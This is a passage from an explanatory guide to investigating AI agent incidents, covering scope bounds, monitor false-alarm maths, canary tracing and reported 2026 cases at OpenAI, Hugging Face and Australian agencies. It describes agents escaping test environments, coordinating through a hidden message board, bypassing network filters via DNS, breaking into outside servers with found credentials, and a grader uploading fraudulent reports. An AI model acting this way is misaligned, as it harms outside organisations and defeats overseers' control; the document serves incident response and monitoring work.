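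The answer to both questions is yes for Opus 4.7. For Kiro, the answer to the first is yes, by Amazon's account, and the second remains open. At the invented firm, the agent's access was certainly too broad, and the firm can narrow it today. Whether the agent should have left the rounding alone depends on whether the new component required the change. A programmer could find out by restoring the old rounding and running the tests.

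## Estimating how far an incident reached

A programmer at the invented firm can restore the old rounding to learn whether that one edit was necessary, but the firm's customers will also want to know what else the agent changed. Investigators can seldom give a single number for the incident's extent. They can usually say that it lies between the misuse they have confirmed and everything the credential could have reached in the period.

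### A lower and an upper bound

Suppose the firm examines 14 days, which is how long its agent software keeps transcripts. In that time the shared account, svc-repo, made 6,000 calls. An investigator compares each call's repository, operation and time with the known jobs of the three programs that use the account, and finds that 5,880 calls match a known job and 120 match none. Among the 120, the investigator confirms three cases of overreach, which touched 2 repositories, although the account could write to 200.

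So the overreach affected at least 2 repositories and at most 200. These figures are bounds, not estimates, and nothing suggests that the true number is near the middle. If the firm publishes only the lower bound, it will probably have to correct it later, and if it publishes only the upper bound, it will alarm people who depend on repositories the agent may never have touched.

The upper bound can also be too low. If a change started the deployment workflow, its effects extend to live programs. If the agent found another credential, svc-repo's permissions no longer limit what it could do. The figure also covers only 14 days, and the agent may have been running for months.

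### Evidence that narrows the gap

Each new piece of evidence can raise the lower bound, by confirming more overreach, or reduce the upper bound, by ruling some out. At the invented firm, the investigation might go like this:

| Evidence | Repositories changed by overreach: at least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmed cases and the account's permissions | 2 | 200 |
| The code host's log and the repositories' own histories: svc-repo changed 58 repositories | 2 | 58 |
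| Network addresses: the agent's machine made changes in 34 of those | 2 | 34 |
| Contents of the changes: in 26 of the 34, the agent only moved components to newer versions | 2 | 8 |
| Transcripts for the 6 unresolved repositories: overreach in 3, necessary edits in 2, transcript missing for 1 | 5 | 6 |

The first check takes little effort and removes most of the uncertainty. Comparing the log with the repositories' histories helps catch missing entries, since a change normally leaves a trace in the code even if the log omits it. The fourth row assumes that nobody had told the agent to leave a particular component alone. Because the transcript is missing, it may never be possible to resolve the difference between the last two figures.

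These figures cover only changes. A repository's history doesn't show whether the agent read or copied it. If the code host doesn't log reads, the upper bound for exposed code remains all 200 repositories, because the agent may have read any of them.

Evidence can also widen the range. If the earliest confirmed case falls on the first of the 14 days, the overreach may well have begun earlier. The code host's log goes back 180 days, but the firm has no transcripts from before the 14 days to explain the older entries.

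### Why a matched call may still be overreach

The 5,880 matched calls need investigating as well as the other 120, because a harmful call can match. If the billing program is one of the agent's 40 repositories, the push that changed the rounding counts as a match because it went to an expected repository, during the agent's nightly run, and used an expected operation. An unmatched call can also be harmless, for instance if an engineer reran a job by hand.

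The firm can test the matched calls by having people read a random sample. If they read 300 and find no overreach, the firm can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the matched calls, or 59, involved overreach. Lowering that limit to 10 calls would require reading about 1,500 and again finding none. If only one call involved overreach, they would need to read 5,586 calls, or 95% of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

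The firm can therefore use sampling to estimate how large its problem is, but not to assure a particular customer that nothing happened to their bill. To do that, the firm has to check the changes that affected the bill.

### How the first classification set the scope at OpenAI

Investigators search the places that fit their idea of what happened. At OpenAI, responders examined the agents' activity on the registry proxy twice before the Hugging Face break-in and formed a different view each time.

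On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tests many network connection points to see which ones answer. According to OpenAI, responders linked the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the registry as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. In a test of hacking ability, a port sweep can look like expected behaviour, and a company that stopped every such run would learn little about its models. But agents had gained administrator access the evening before, and OpenAI mentions an unauthorised account only among the findings of 5 July. Once responders have attributed an alert to a test, they have little reason to look for new administrator accounts.

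After the outage of 4 July, responders found that account and treated the registry as compromised. The leaders responsible for detection and response still did not learn how significant the message board was, and the agents had a new board within days.

If responders had classified the communication between separate runs as the incident, its scope would have included every run that could write to the registry and extended back at least to May, when an internal team saw an agent using the board. A search that wide might have found the agents' earlier use of strangers' Hugging Face tokens. This is easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

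How a company classified an incident also influenced who heard about it. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in through its conventional incident response and disclosed it publicly the next day. OpenAI regarded its agents' activity on a wiki as another instance of misalignment, a problem it had already described in its research. An outside site may suffer the same disruption whichever label the company uses.

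### How the known scope grew

OpenAI's public account of its agents' activity expanded for months after July:

- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.
- **By 30 July:** It had added four accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026).
- **16 September:** It disclosed six more incidents, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported.
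- **Early October:** It had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).
- **16 October:** Its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

These figures count different things. One incident can affect many organisations, and an organisation that received an alert may have suffered very little. The growth also doesn't mean that the agents' behaviour was getting worse, because most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The four it added in mid-October were all from June, and it had been unaware of three of them until August or September.

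OpenAI also underestimated at first what it had to switch off. By 23 July, it had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP that cites NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made 27 of them public.

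No court has tested these allegations. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, an OpenAI spokesperson calls the company's investigation extensive and transparent, and says every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If the figures are right, outsiders can examine only about a third of the cases OpenAI recognises, so their lower bound on the number of cases is well below the company's.

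### Searching old records

OpenAI found many of these incidents by reviewing stored records of agent activity. The review covers 50 petabytes and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), relaying a Guardian report. On 29 September, the review found that in June agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires.

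People cannot read that much material, so a company has to use a monitor, a program that flags suspicious sessions. Suppose a company has a million agent sessions on record, and 1 in 1,000 involved overreach. Its monitor catches 95% of the overreach and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. The results would be:

- 950 real cases flagged (95% of 1,000)
- 50 real cases missed
- 9,990 harmless sessions flagged (1% of 999,000)

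Fewer than 9% of the 10,940 flagged sessions would be real cases, because the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions and there are 999 of those for every real case. People would need about 2,700 hours to read the flagged sessions at 15 minutes each.

Companies can reduce how much they have to read by adding more layers of automated review. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI first uses probes to look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

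Suppose a second layer in the invented example keeps 90% of the real cases and filters out 95% of the false alarms. People then have about 1,350 sessions to read, and nearly two-thirds of those are real cases. But the company now misses 145 real cases instead of 50.

In principle, the company can estimate the number of real cases without reading everything. If a monitor flags *F* of *N* sessions, catches a share *s* of the overreach and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the number of real cases is about

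(*F* − *fN*) / (*s* − *f*).

With the figures above, that is (10,940 − 10,000) / 0.94 = 1,000. A small error in *f* changes this estimate a lot. If the monitor wrongly flags 1.05% of harmless sessions instead of 1%, the same 10,940 flags imply only about 470 real cases, and if the rate is 0.95%, they imply about 1,530. Few companies are likely to know their false-alarm rate that precisely.

The catch rate *s* is harder to measure because a company can test its monitor only on overreach it already knows about. OpenAI says hindsight helped it better detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident. That makes similar cases easier to find but gives much less assurance about unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's first scan missed an incident that its wider search later found.

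AI models that judge other models can also fail. Forlini describes how an internal OpenAI model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader that scored the work did not consistently flag this. In an incident on 6 October, another automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. Graders and monitors do different jobs, but these failures are a good reason to have people check a sample of what any automated reviewer passes as harmless.

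### What "tens of thousands" counted

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Unnamed sources gave this figure and said it could grow much larger. Readers could easily mistake it for a count of break-ins.

Mills's sources counted cases where a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a test environment, hijacking a website, setting up a message board or trying to avoid monitoring. The sources also counted failed attempts. Some cases came from real-world use and others from tests akin to red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. As far as anyone knew, most had not caused real-world harm.

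A count this broad can become very large without a correspondingly large number of victims. Mills notes that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of tests that it couldn't solve any other way. At that rate, 700,000 such runs would produce 10,500 attempts. This is only an illustration of how a low rate can produce a large count, since most tests are less likely to provoke escape attempts.

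The cases were also still under investigation, and some may turn out to be false alarms. In the million-session example, the company could accurately announce on the day the monitor finished that it was "investigating 10,940 incidents", although only 950 of them were real.

The report is still useful evidence that the companies had far more to examine than they had published. But the tens of thousands can't be compared directly with the 80 or so losses of control in the California complaint, because the two counts cover different companies and probably use very different thresholds. Anyone who publishes a count of agent incidents needs to say whether it includes failed attempts, deliberate provocations and unconfirmed cases.

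### The 53 images

More searching will not always establish how far an incident reached. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. These users had not opted out of having their data used for training. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the agents posted the images to image-hosting sites.

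OpenAI could not link the images to the accounts they came from, so it cannot notify the owners individually. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, report that the company declined to say when the agents posted the images, or whether the images identified real people or were AI-generated. The public therefore knows how many images OpenAI found, but not whose they were or how long they were online.

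The link between the data and user accounts may be missing for privacy reasons. Companies often strip account details from training data so that staff and models can't connect it with a person. If OpenAI did this, the same measure prevented it from warning users after the incident.

One possible compromise is to keep a separate table that links each stored item to an account, and to let only a few people open it, only after an incident. But that table would be sensitive too, and it would weaken the protection that removing names was meant to provide. A company has to make this choice before collecting the data.

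### Salesloft Drift and the stored tokens

When an incident involves a store of credentials, the upper bound on its reach can be far above the first confirmed misuse. Companies use Drift, an AI chat product from the sales software maker Salesloft, to talk to potential customers on their websites. They give it OAuth tokens to connect it to other systems, such as the customer database Salesforce.

In August 2025, an outside intruder used stolen tokens for Drift, Salesloft's chat product, to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Drift itself did not overreach, but the receiving systems received valid tokens from a program their customers had approved. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens connecting Drift to Salesforce on 20 August. Salesloft initially said that customers who had not connected the two were unaffected.

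On 28 August, Google's threat intelligence team widened its estimate of the incident's scope after finding that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The team advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

That advice moved from the lower bound, the two connections investigators had confirmed were misused, to the upper bound, every connection whose token was exposed to the intruder. Waiting for proof of misuse for each one would have left the intruder with working tokens. Replacing them all broke some connections and made a lot of work for customers, which was a reasonable tradeoff.

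The intruder also searched the exported Salesforce data for passwords and keys to other systems, so a customer who had pasted a cloud password into a support ticket had to investigate that cloud account too. The period to investigate also grew, because Salesloft later found that the intruder had been in its GitHub account between March and June, months before the exports.

At the invented firm, replacing the svc-repo credential would likewise be sensible before anyone knows how far the agent went. This would stop further misuse of the credential and any copies of it, but the firm would still have to consider all 200 repositories for the previous 14 days. The firm should save the logs and transcripts first, because restarting or rebuilding an agent can delete them.

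### Whether the new response rules would help

OpenAI's August report includes new rules for handling alerts. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This reverses the default of 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had shown a need to stop it. OpenAI is also developing severity levels that specify when staff must escalate. Unauthorised coordination between runs is one of the triggers, so staff would have had to escalate the message board even without a break-in. In September, Fried and Sabin reported that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which could help when one team sees something that another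 team would recognise as important.

The 30-minute rule takes a lot of work to follow if most alerts are false. If the million sessions in the invented example covered 30 days, the monitor would raise 333 false alarms a day. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI uses AI to triage almost all initial security alerts before they reach an analyst, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. But dismissing an alert can itself be a high-impact decision, and nobody may notice that it was until much later.

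OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the July activity. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to intervene. But OpenAI had already studied this incident closely when it ran the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

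An incident on 20 September was a fairer test because it was new. According to Tom's Hardware, a model in training got past the network filters by sending queries through the environment's internal DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. Detection had improved greatly since July. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

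Forlini reports that OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If the block holds, it may help investigators more than better monitoring would, because they could rule out direct contact with outside systems without reading transcripts. The September incident is a reason to test the block.

Outsiders may also learn more about what the monitors miss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four organisations access to its models and internal systems. METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will assess whether the safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers. If either publishes a measured catch rate, readers could judge OpenAI's incident counts much more confidently.

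Official advice on estimating an incident's extent is still mostly designed for intrusions. NIST advises searching other potential targets for indicators of compromise, such as a known malicious file or address, and for signs that the intruder has kept access. An agent that exceeds its scope with a valid credential may leave neither. Investigators could instead look for other runs in which an agent faced the same situation, such as the same failed login or missing file. At the invented firm, they could start with the other nights when a new component broke the tests.

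## Tracing an agent's actions across organisations

The invented firm can check what its agent did on other nights because it has the agent's transcripts. When an agent gets into another company's systems, the evidence is split between at least two organisations, and neither can search the other's records.

### What each side can see

Suppose the update agent finds a supplier's access key in a public file and uses it to download a component from the supplier's private registry. The supplier's log records the key, the component, the time and a network address belonging to a cloud company. It doesn't record the firm's name, the agent's instruction or whether the caller was an agent. The firm's transcript contains the missing details, but nobody at the firm has a reason to read it until somebody complains, and the supplier doesn't know which firm to contact.

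*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) adds a third party, the vendor that runs the model on the operator's behalf. The vendor's logs record which customer made each call, but when the vendor receives a complaint about odd traffic, it has no quick way to find the right session among all those running at the time.

Chocron and colleagues accept that human intruders leave the same gap, which investigators can usually close in a single case by combining platform records, network logs, payments and court orders. They argue that this won't scale, because each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations. The evidence they cite is only an analogy with reports of software flaws, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and exceeded NIST's capacity to process them. The more than 100 organisations that OpenAI had alerted by early October are better evidence, since they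 all trace back to one operator.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which two organisations each held part of the evidence. OpenAI's agents first took over an outside application to work from. On 11 July they published datasets on Hugging Face, and flaws in how the company processed datasets caused its servers to disclose secrets and later to run the agents' commands. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, taken full control of at least one production machine, collected credentials for cloud, code and messaging services, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

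### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it but not who. OpenAI had the transcripts but did not know that they described an attack on Hugging Face. The two halves came together over five days:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It had worked out that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but could not say which model powered it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
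- **19 July:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with its package registry. Nothing linked the alert to Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them.

Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the last call was meant to get the credentials revoked. OpenAI recognised the connection only when it heard that they had already been revoked. It publicly disclosed its role the next day.

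The match is stronger evidence for some kinds of credential than for others. Agents had found 14 user tokens in a public dataset, and an unrelated intruder could have found the same ones. A secret taken from inside Hugging Face's servers would be much stronger evidence, because few people could have had it. OpenAI doesn't say which kind the two replaced credentials were, only that they meant a shared incident was possible. But Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's registry, and three matches of different kinds are unlikely to be a coincidence.

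The date when Hugging Face first noticed that network name isn't public. If it had the name by 17 July and had shared it with OpenAI, the two companies might have made the connection three days earlier. But a company that doesn't know who attacked it has good reason to keep such details from anyone who contacts it.

Luck also played a part. The 19 July alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face for six days. If they had not attacked OpenAI's systems on the 19th, OpenAI's responders would have had less reason to look in the storage account.

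Until 20 July, Hugging Face could not rule out either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model running on someone's own machines. Its refusal to guess looks wise, because a mistaken attribution in those few days could itself have done serious damage. The security writer Schneier says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

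### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. It relied mainly on logs on the outside application, some of which it retrieved while stopping the intrusion. It then matched these with records from its own servers. Many of the agents' commands were encrypted and split into pieces, and Hugging Face used a language model to help decipher most of them.

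Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

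noze gives the number of actions for each day:

| Day in July | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up outside control |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Entering and spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

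The agents took 4,914 actions in the first two days, 28% of the total, and did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until the third. Hugging Face's own server logs could have shown little of that early activity. Without the agents' logs, which were found on somebody else's machine, the reconstructed timeline would probably have started two days late, and an affected company can't count on finding such logs.

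An incident's duration depends on whether it covers the whole campaign or only the part inside one organisation. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the part inside its infrastructure about two and a half. Hugging Face's staff can use the shorter figure to decide which of their own logs to search, but anyone else whose systems the agents used needs the longer one.

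The count of seventeen thousand actions is also a poor guide to how much harm was done. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that most of them failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said that every destructive call the agent made to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign of caution, and it may have been, but a dry run is also a convenient way to test whether a stolen credential has permission to do something.

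The two companies' accounts of 9 July differ by several hours. Dubach reports that Hugging Face puts the first recovered command with full administrator rights on the outside application at 04:01 UTC. In OpenAI's chronology, agents first ran code there at 08:30 and were first confirmed to have those rights at 11:34. OpenAI recorded what it could confirm, so it may have missed an earlier agent. If so, Hugging Face, the victim, recovered an event that OpenAI, the operator, had overlooked in its own records.

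In other respects the operator's records were far more informative. Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", but the transcripts and messages at OpenAI showed that about 700 agents took part. Hundreds of agents working through one outside machine can look like a single intruder. Hugging Face also had to infer the agents' motive from their actions, and concluded that they wanted to steal the test solutions. METR and Redwood, which could read the agents' reasoning, thought the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer.

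### Accounts and machines in between

OpenAI added the four accounts on other services to its public disclosure, and its August report later described two of the outside footholds in detail. Each was an account or machine belonging to a customer of a larger service.

The agents launched the intrusion from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online to run CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. Anyone could use the application without logging in, so its owner technically allowed the agents to send it a test submission. But the agents also exploited it to take control of the container it ran in. They used the container to relay requests and later connected it to Hugging Face's private network. Modal said that its own platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way", which is consistent with OpenAI's account because the flaw was in the customer's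 application.

Each organisation saw a different part of the agent's activity. The application run by Modal's customer received test submissions. Modal ran a container that was making outside connections, as containers often do. Hugging Face received traffic from a machine at Modal. An investigator at Hugging Face who traced the traffic only as far as that machine would have suspected Modal's customer, who was also a victim.

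The second foothold was the outside storage account. OpenAI calls the service "Organization 1" and says that agents used a credential that one of the service's users had already exposed. From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored stolen credentials, responses from other systems and attack files there. OpenAI found no sign that the activity affected the service beyond this account. To the storage service, the activity would have looked like a user uploading files to their own repository. Yet the account was the main link between the two investigations, because the agents had used it against both companies.

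Agents also passed data through public text-sharing sites, a web-testing service and a service that takes screenshots of web pages. Fully reconstructing what the agents did might require records from all of these services, but they had little reason to keep records of what looked like ordinary free use. Most could not have known that anything was wrong.

### The Medicare portal

In Australia, OpenAI discovered that one of its internal agents had broken into a government server, and the affected agency, Services Australia, learned of it from an email. OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and meant it to use published statistics. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands,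 without an account or password, on the server of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give the sequence in Canberra time:

- **19 June, about 4–5 am:** The agent got into the portal. This was still 18 June in UTC, the date that most accounts give.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review of old training and test runs.
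- **10 September, 2:42 am:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2:12 pm:** Staff found the email in a daily check of that inbox.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the flaw was real.
- **19 September:** The Prime Minister's office and the main national cybersecurity bodies had been told, nine days after the email.

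IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays a company statement that the review identified the activity in mid-August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), a report on the parliamentary hearing of 6 October, gives only the month, August. The tabled documents are more precise and consistent with both accounts. They show that OpenAI knew by 12 August at the latest. The email therefore came at least 29 days after OpenAI knew, and 83 days after the intrusion.

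Those 83 days consist of two delays. For up to 54 days, OpenAI had the evidence in its stored records but had not found it, and faster searching would have helped. For the other 29 or more days, it knew and did not tell the agency. During that time it published its long technical report on the Hugging Face incident without mentioning the Australian agencies.

The delay did not produce an accurate notice, although a company might defend one as time needed to get the facts right. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and said that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI may have found more in the meantime, or the agency may have recognised credentials in files that OpenAI had taken for ordinary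 settings. Either way, Services Australia could have started replacing those credentials earlier if the first notice had mentioned them. In both accounts, OpenAI said it had found no access to individual patients' records.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and that its review would go back to November 2025. Prompt notice helps affected parties preserve evidence as well as make repairs. OpenAI's transcript can show which commands the agent sent, but only the agency can check what its server did with them, and it may keep its logs for less than 12 weeks.

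Choosing a better recipient would also have helped. The email sat unread in a public inbox for about 36 hours, and the agency then took several more days to confirm that the unexpected message about a security flaw was genuine.

### A second intended scope

OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian agencies, which IT-Online describes:

| Agency | What the agents used | What they obtained |
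|---|---|---|
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Credentials that its public crime map supplies to visitors' browsers | Settings, job logs and website metadata |
| Victorian Department of Health | An exposed access key | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Outside browsing and download services | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public |

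These cases are harder to classify than the Medicare one. The crime map sent its credential to everyone who opened the page, so the agent's requests were arguably within its permissions, but the Bureau may never have meant visitors to read its job logs. In the Victorian case, OpenAI says it is unclear how accessible the information should have been, and that this depends on the agency's access policies. At the health institute, the downloads seem to have been harmless, but agents also separately tried and failed to get past access controls.

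When an agent uses somebody else's system, there are two intended scopes: what the operator asked the agent to do and what the system's owner meant visitors to do. OpenAI can tell from its transcripts and instructions whether the agent kept to its task, but not whether the Bureau wanted anyone to read those logs. The Bureau doesn't know what OpenAI had asked for. Both have to provide this information before anyone can say whether the action was permitted, overreach or a break-in.

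### A protocol for finding the account behind an agent

Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations largely because both happened to have the same credentials. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make such connections deliberately, using *canaries*, distinctive pieces of content planted where an agent will read them. An agent normally passes what it reads to its model, so the canary ends up in the model vendor's log next to the account that called the model.

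The protocol runs as follows:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company, that model vendors have agreed to deal with.
2. The authority secretly chooses several canaries from a large set that suits the situation.
3. It places them in something the agent is about to read, such as a reply to its message or a page on a site it is visiting.
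4. It notes when the agent reads them.
5. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window to the vendor.
6. The vendor searches the calls it logged in that window for any that contain enough of the canaries.
7. If it finds a match, it identifies the session and the account. It can then warn the operator, restrict or stop the agent, and preserve the records. The authority may need a legal order to learn who the operator is.

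The simplest canary is an unusual string of characters. In the paper's example, a support message contains the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. If the last six characters are random letters and digits, there are 36⁶ possible codes, or about 2.2 billion. If a vendor logs a million calls in the window and 1,000 of them contain an unrelated code of the same form, the chance that any of those codes matches the canary by accident is about 1 in 2.2 million.

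An operator who wants to avoid detection can put a program between the agent and the model to reword everything and remove odd codes. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are made of properties the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject, layout and style on a web page, or the topic and tone of a phone call. If the program strips these out, the agent can no longer work properly with the page or the caller.

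Properties like these are less distinctive than a random code, so the vendor needs several of them. Suppose 100,000 sessions are active in the window, and each property appears independently in a tenth of the unrelated ones. A search for all six planted properties would produce 0.1 false matches on average. If the vendor accepts sessions with at least five of the six, because the operator may have removed one, the average rises to about 5.5. Real properties are unlikely to be independent, since certain subjects and layouts go together, and this would usually make false matches more common. The search therefore gives the vendor a list of candidates to investigate.

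Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on agents that handled communication, web and cyber tasks. They report near-perfect detection with simple strings when the operator isn't trying to hide, and say that semantic canaries withstood attempts to rewrite them. They conclude that vendors could run the search at the scale of a large service. The narrow time window reduces the work involved by limiting the search to a few minutes of logs rather than months. Vendors would still have to keep searchable logs of what customers send to their models, which some customers' contracts forbid.

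The protocol has other limits:

- It can't find an agent whose operator runs the model on its own machines.
- The authority has to reach the agent while it is still active and get it to read something.
- The vendor has to be honest, and has to search every account the agent might have used.
- A match identifies an account. If an agent is using a stolen key, the account belongs to the victim of the theft.

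The last limit is serious because agents have often picked up strangers' credentials. A match also doesn't show what the operator asked for, but it leads investigators to the session, and from there to the model's inputs and outputs.

Hugging Face might have been able to use this protocol on 11 or 12 July, when agents were exchanging commands and results through a dataset on its platform. It could have planted a code there, but it would have had to leave the intruders connected for a while, which few companies would want to do. It would also have had to ask several vendors, because it didn't know whose model was involved. OpenAI would have needed to search its internal research runs as well as its customers' accounts.

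Canaries, which are distinctive strings planted in files that no visitor should open, would not have helped Services Australia because it did not know it had an intruder. Someone would still have had to notice that an agent had read one of these files before asking a vendor to search for the string.

The protocol also raises a privacy problem, because the vendor searches text from customers who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor accept requests only from authenticated authorities with a legitimate basis, limit how many they can make, and keep a record of each. An exact search for a random code reveals little about anyone else's text, but a search for a topic and a tone could bring up many innocent conversations.

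### Comparing both sides' records

Once two organisations know they are looking at the same incident, they can use their separate records to estimate how many actions both have missed. Suppose an affected service finds 1,000 of an agent's actions in its logs, the operator finds 800 in its transcripts, and 640 appear on both lists. The service found 640 of the operator's 800, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the agent's actions, the agent took 1,250 actions in total. The two lists together contain 1,160 different actions, so about 90 would be on neither.

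If the two companies' lists contain *a* and *b* actions and share *m*, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Biologists use the same method to count animals by marking and recapturing them. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an action more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, both companies tend to notice the same conspicuous actions and miss the same quiet ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. A low overlap would still be a clear sign that neither company had seen most of the incident.

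This comparison requires both organisations to share their lists. They may be reluctant, because the records contain secrets and either organisation might sue the other. An independent investigator with access to both sets of records could compare them without showing either organisation the other's.

The outside review of the Hugging Face incident was narrower than that. METR and Redwood Research, who worked mainly from OpenAI's material for 7 to 13 July, treated three matters as out of scope:

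- the earlier incidents in training
- the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems
- OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs

OpenAI did not pay for the review, but it controlled the reviewers' access. For the week under review, they could check OpenAI's account against transcripts and messages, and they were free enough to reach a different conclusion about the agents' motive. A review of one week can't establish when the behaviour began, or whether similar agents had reached other organisations in June, as they had in Australia.

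The review also leaves open how well OpenAI responded, because it does not cover the decision of 27 June to let the evaluation continue or the failure to recognise the incident before 20 July. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's own report for information about both. OpenAI says that the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was supporting OpenAI's lawyers rather than publishing an independent review.

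Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader in one respect, because it gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents. An operator can share its transcripts on its own, but it can't grant access to the logs of the companies whose systems its agents entered. A reviewer who also wants those logs has to ask each company separately.

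## What the law asks, and by when

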